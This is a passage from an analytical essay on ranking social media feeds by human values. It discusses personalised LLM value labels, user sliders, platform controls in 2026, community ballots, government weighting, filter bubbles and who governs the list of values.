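Epstein and colleagues therefore built a model of each reader. They first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and used principal component analysis to find patterns in their disagreements. It took 25 patterns to account for 86% of the variation. If people differed mainly over one thing, such as politics, one or two would have been enough. For each pattern, the researchers picked the combination of post and value that represented it best, which gave them 25 questions. One asks how far a post about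 "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism.

A new reader answers these questions once. For each value, a small model then combines the answers with the trained GPT-4o's labels to predict the rating this reader would give. Labelling is the expensive step, and it happens only once per post, not once for each reader.

The personalised labels reached a rank correlation of 0.334 with the reader's own ratings, 66% higher than another person's ratings (0.201) and 28% higher than the average of the other readers' ratings. Most of the improvement over another person came from training on averages, which raised the correlation to 0.294. Personalisation added the last 0.04, a gain of about 14%.

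Even this gain may be smaller for new users. The researchers tested the model on posts it hadn't seen, but it had trained on the same readers' ratings of other posts and could have learned to recognise individuals by their 25 answers. It also trained on 3,000 posts, five times as many as the averaging model, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Testing on new people and training a version without the 25 answers would settle both questions.

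The questions also cover only some of the values. None is about humility, although people disagreed about humility almost as much as about caring, and the personal model changed the labels for humility more than for any other value. The paper acknowledges these gaps and presents the method as a proof of concept.

Personalisation makes sense only if people's differences are stable. Someone who gives a post 4 for caring today might give it 2 next week because of a passing mood, which a questionnaire can't predict. Having the same people rate the same posts twice would show how much of the disagreement lasts. The 25 answers did help, which suggests that at least a small part of it does. A stronger model than GPT-4o could make fewer mistakes, but readers would still disagree with each other.

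A designer could also keep the average and record how much readers differ. *Will Annotators Disagree?* studies how to identify arguments whose values people will dispute. A feed could use such predictions to give disputed labels less weight, so that a post with ratings of 0 and 6 would move less in the ranking than one that everybody rates 2 or 3. Users would then see fewer posts that look out of place to them, but also fewer of the posts that a minority of readers would have valued most.

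Personal labels carry a risk that average labels don't, because a record of which posts a person finds caring or patriotic would help an advertiser or a campaign tailor its wording to that person. Epstein and colleagues warn about this kind of targeting. Their method doesn't need a user's age, religion or party, but several of the 25 questions are about Palestine, Christmas or the Republican primaries, so the answers could reveal much of the same information.

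## Whose priorities the weights should express

Even if a model labelled every post exactly as its readers would, somebody would still have to choose the weights. Researchers have proposed at least four things the weights could express. A hypothetical nurse's case shows how much they can differ.

| What the weights express | How a designer could find it out | The nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| The values a person holds | A survey such as the PVQ | She ranks caring above everything else |
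| The content a person wants to see | Sliders, or a request in her own words | After a shift she wants jokes |
| A community's norms | Votes, rules or moderators | Her running club likes encouragement and dislikes boasting |
| A society's public goods | Laws, platform policy or research | Fewer posts that endorse political violence |

A platform could say that a feed built on any of these reflects human values, so the claim means little unless the platform also says whose values and in what sense.

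### Values in life and posts on a screen

In the slider experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, the 47 participants with all 19 sliders had filled in the PVQ first, so the researchers could compare each person's survey scores with their slider weights. The correlation averaged 0.39. It was positive for 44 people but statistically significant for only 18, partly because a correlation across 19 values has to exceed about 0.46 to reach the usual significance threshold. For someone with the average correlation, the survey scores account for about 15% of the variation in the weights.

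Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that people set the sliders to reflect their personal values. This is partly true, and measurement error may make the link look weaker than it is. If each measure had a reliability of 0.7 (the correlation between two rounds of the same person's answers), a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.39. But the study's design probably also raised the observed correlation. Participants had just answered 57 questions about their values and were asked to create the feed that best matched those values. The correlation might have been lower if the researchers had asked for the feed people would most like to read that evening.

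The nurse, for example, values caring but has had enough of it by the evening. Other people want posts that go against their values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted to see the misinformation reaching their friends and family so they could discuss it with them.

People can also give a value low priority without disliking it. The PVQ scores in this study measure relative importance and can be negative. Suppose someone rates only three values, giving caring 6, tradition 5 and achievement 4 out of 6. Subtracting her average of 5 gives scores of 1, 0 and -1. A system that used these scores as weights would push posts about achievement to the bottom of her feed, although she rated achievement above the middle of the scale. The single-value experiment avoided this problem because it gave one highly rated value a weight of 1 and ignored the rest.

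The best argument for using people's values is that momentary wants can be a poor guide too. One person Kolluri and colleagues interviewed tries to stay with the accounts she follows but often drifts to the recommended posts, which she called a "time drain". In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, young adults preferred the feeds they had curated to one that maximized engagement, and they cared more about diversity, accuracy and ethics than about entertainment. Sliders can capture such considered wishes without a survey of life priorities. The wishes depend on the setting, though. Among the 16 values popular with both groups of Alexandria users, who were arranging a whole feed rather than just news, "Cheerful" had the highest average weight in the full library.

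### The case for user control

People disagree about what they want to see, so a central rule can't suit all of them. Platforms typically rank misinformation lower for everyone, including users who want to know what their relatives are reading. Platforms can also misapply central rules. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that minority users who describe the racist language used against them report that platforms mistake their posts for hate speech.

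Without proper controls, some people "like" posts they don't care about, hoping to crowd out others. One interviewee in the Alexandria study used the "Not interested" button, but the unwanted subject came back after one wrong click. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, users overwhelmingly want more say over their feeds, yet most available tools only remove harmful content.

The evidence that people can use value controls well comes entirely from single sessions with participants in the United States. In the larger Alexandria study, people re-ranked their feeds 6.8 times on average in ten minutes, so their weights were still provisional. Kolluri and colleagues ask whether users would return to engagement ranking after a while, which would support the platforms' view that people prefer it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues add that an engagement algorithm might learn from what people click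 in a value-ranked feed, so the two rankings could become more alike over time.

### What large platforms let users ask for in late 2026

Large platforms gave users more say during 2026, mainly over topics. In October, Meta announced a menu where Facebook users can add and manage topics (*Your Algorithm, Your Words*, 2026). They can also describe in their own words what they want more or less of, and the recommendations change within the same session. Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed in June, but Bell points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) that users can't ask it for more posts from accounts they follow.

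*YouTube will soon let you generate custom feeds* (Holt, 2026) covers a YouTube feature, announced in September, that gives users more freedom. Google's Gemini model builds a separate feed from a written description, such as 30- to 40-minute podcasts for the commute. The table draws mostly on two overviews, HotNews.ro's *Rețelele sociale vor să ne facă un „cadou”* in Romanian and *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026) in Ukrainian.

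| Platform | What users can state |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Topics, and wishes in their own words |
| Instagram | Topics to see more or less of |
| Threads | Topics to see more or less of for one, three or seven days |
| TikTok | Topics, set with sliders, and words or hashtags to filter out |
| YouTube | A description of a whole feed |

Meta's announcement doesn't include a list of values. A Facebook user could type "more posts in which strangers help each other", which comes close to asking for caring, but the announcement doesn't explain how the model would recognise such posts. The user can only guess how the model interpreted her request, whereas anyone can read Alexandria's definition of spam and see that it is faulty.

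The platforms also keep the final decision. HotNews.ro describes the user's instructions as one signal among several, and Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, makes the same point about Facebook. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect that platforms would likewise use value scores alongside engagement. A simple way to combine the two is

final score = (1 − λ) × engagement + λ × values

where both scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is the share given to values. Suppose one post has an engagement score of 0.9 and a value score of 0, and another has 0.4 and 1. The second post ranks higher only if λ is more than a third. Below that, a user can push every slider to its limit and still see the first post on top. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much the user's weights count, and on a large platform that is the company.

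### Communities and ballots

Some norms work only if people share them. If one member of a running club mutes boasting in her own feed, everyone else still sees it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that a community such as a subreddit could create a feed that represents its priorities, while members could still adjust their personal feeds. Existing networks offer parts of this. Mastodon users can choose between servers with different rules, and Bluesky users can subscribe to feeds that other people have made.

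*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that communities design and publish feeds based on shared values. It also proposes recommenders that users could copy and modify, and a daily ballot on temporary priorities, such as more local news.

A ballot still has losers, as the split over "Equality" among users of the full Alexandria library illustrates. If the sliders had been votes, Equality would have won by 16 to 13, and 28 of the 44 people would have received a priority they hadn't asked for. A daily ballot limits the damage of any one result, but a minority with stable preferences could lose every day. Its members could leave for another server or feed, which is easy if they only use it for a hobby but much harder if their friends and customers stay behind.

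### Companies, governments and public goods

The argument for central control is that some benefits depend on what everybody sees. If political hostility grows, most of the harm falls on other people, so a man who enjoys insults aimed at the other party has no strong reason to reduce them in his own feed. Field experiments found small improvements in partisan animosity when researchers set the rankings for participants. Individual sliders may not deliver such improvements, even if they are worth having.

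Companies already make these choices. Bernstein and colleagues mention TikTok's ambition to be "the last happy corner of the internet", which can mean showing less politics, and Meta's statement that amplifying political content isn't a goal of Threads. They ask whether a single chief executive should decide which of a society's values matter most. If a company made its weights explicit and published them, researchers, users and civil society could at least see the decision and argue about it.

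Government control of the weights is a harder problem, because a government could raise "Lawfulness" and lower "Independent thoughts" without deleting a single post. Authors would notice only that they had fewer readers. A hidden weight of -0.5 on "Independent thoughts" would subtract 3 points from a post with the top label of 6, cancelling the 3 points it gains from a user who set her own slider to 0.5. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that companies or governments could force values on people. They promise to discuss protections against this, but their discussion section covers limits on users instead.

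In the United States, the First Amendment might prevent the government from interfering with a platform's weights at all. Bernstein and colleagues leave open both that question and whether a platform's own choice of values is protected speech. They suggest settling value conflicts through democratic participation and a bill of rights. Presumably, people would vote on the weights, and the bill of rights would limit what the majority could impose on others.

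Bernstein and colleagues warn that institutions built on a popular value can end up discouraging it. Historically Protestant places disapproved of debt, for example, yet their households now owe the most. They also cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that marginalised groups need spaces of their own because they lack equal access to general debate. Engagement ranking can help people in such groups find each other, but it can also help harassers find them. A ranking that favoured calm agreement across society might make both less likely.

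### Whether value-based feeds enclose people

A choice of values can also be an unintended political choice. Kolluri and colleagues point out that conservatives tend to favour conservation values and liberals tend to favour universalism. They warn of a "values-based filter bubble", in which users give more weight only to the values that fit their ideology and see less varied content.

A modest link between a value and political leaning can have a large effect at the top of a feed. Suppose the available political posts are half conservative and half liberal, and the conservative ones score half a standard deviation higher on tradition. If the scores follow a bell curve and the feed shows only the top-scoring tenth, about 71% of its political posts will be conservative. A user who asked for family customs and old recipes, and never mentioned a party, could get this result.

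It is unclear whether this would be worse than what people have now. Engagement ranking may already narrow their feeds, and it gives them no control for widening them. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, first published by Liu, Shivaram and colleagues in 2024, offers indirect evidence. The researchers built a news recommender that showed people the political interests it had inferred and let them edit those interests. Most users ended up with less extreme news, but some moved to more extreme news. Many who moved to the centre also saw a narrower range of politics. This can happen because ten centrist articles have the same average position as five from the left and five from the right. These users adjusted political interests, so people who adjust values might behave differently. Neither Jahanbakhsh's team nor Kolluri's reports the political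 mix of the feeds people made.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to limit how far a user can change the amount of any value in her feed, with the limits set at percentiles of what all users see. Suppose a tenth of users see fewer than 2 posts expressing tradition in every hundred, and another tenth see more than 30. With limits at these points, someone who set Tradition to -1 would still see about 2 in every hundred. This would protect common values better than rare ones. If a tenth of users never see a post about humility, the lower limit for humility is zero and anyone can mute it. Limits would also bind people with good reasons to avoid something, such as a bereaved parent who doesn't want posts about happy families.

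The other remedy is a bridging algorithm, which looks for posts that people on different sides appreciate and that express values the user hasn't chosen. A conservative might see a post about tolerance that other conservatives had liked. This seems less intrusive than a fixed quota, but it favours agreeable posts, and a user may most need to hear an unpopular argument.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested neither remedy on value-ranked feeds. Stray and colleagues tested bridging on real platforms, with mixed results, but users had no list of values to weight. Kolluri and colleagues call for nudges towards more varied content but didn't test any.

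### What nobody can weight, and who may change the list

Users, communities and governments can weight only the values on the list. When Kolluri and colleagues asked people who had a single source list what was missing, the answers included "queerness" and "ally-ship". The full library doesn't contain them either, and no setting of the existing sliders expresses them. "Tolerance" is probably the nearest entry, but a user who raised its weight would get posts about tolerance between religions, while a gay couple's post about their new kitchen would probably score 0.

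Whoever writes the list of values limits everyone who later sets the weights. An omitted value is also harder to notice than one with a negative weight, because users see no slider for it.

Kolluri and colleagues describe two ways to run a growing library of values. A steering committee could review each proposed value for accuracy and appropriateness, as some open-source software projects do with new code. Or the library could accept any value that doesn't break a set of rules, and users would subscribe to the ones they wanted. Bernstein and colleagues imagine a stricter collection of well-tested measures from social science that any platform could use. Value cards written from interviews could supply entries for any of these.

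A committee might have caught the faulty definition of spam, but it would also have to decide whether queerness is a value, and the people most affected might not be on it. An open library would accept the queerness entry at once, but it would also accept one called "Honesty" whose definition favours a political party. Weights that a platform applies to everyone need stricter review than weights users choose for themselves, because a bad entry reaches every feed instead of harming only the users who picked it.

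Removing or merging values raises problems that adding them doesn't. Alexandria replaced "Happiness" with "Cheerful". If a library already in use did the same, a user with a weight of 1 on Happiness would either lose that preference or have it moved to Cheerful, which might fill her feed with jokes she didn't want. Editing a definition is even harder to notice, because the sliders stay where they were while the labels applied to content change. Keeping the old versions and notifying people who had set a weight would help with both problems.

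Kolluri and colleagues leave open who should moderate the library and whether any moderation criteria could be universal. Giving each community its own library would avoid a single set of criteria, but a user who belonged to two communities might find that "Respect" meant politeness in one and obedience in the other.
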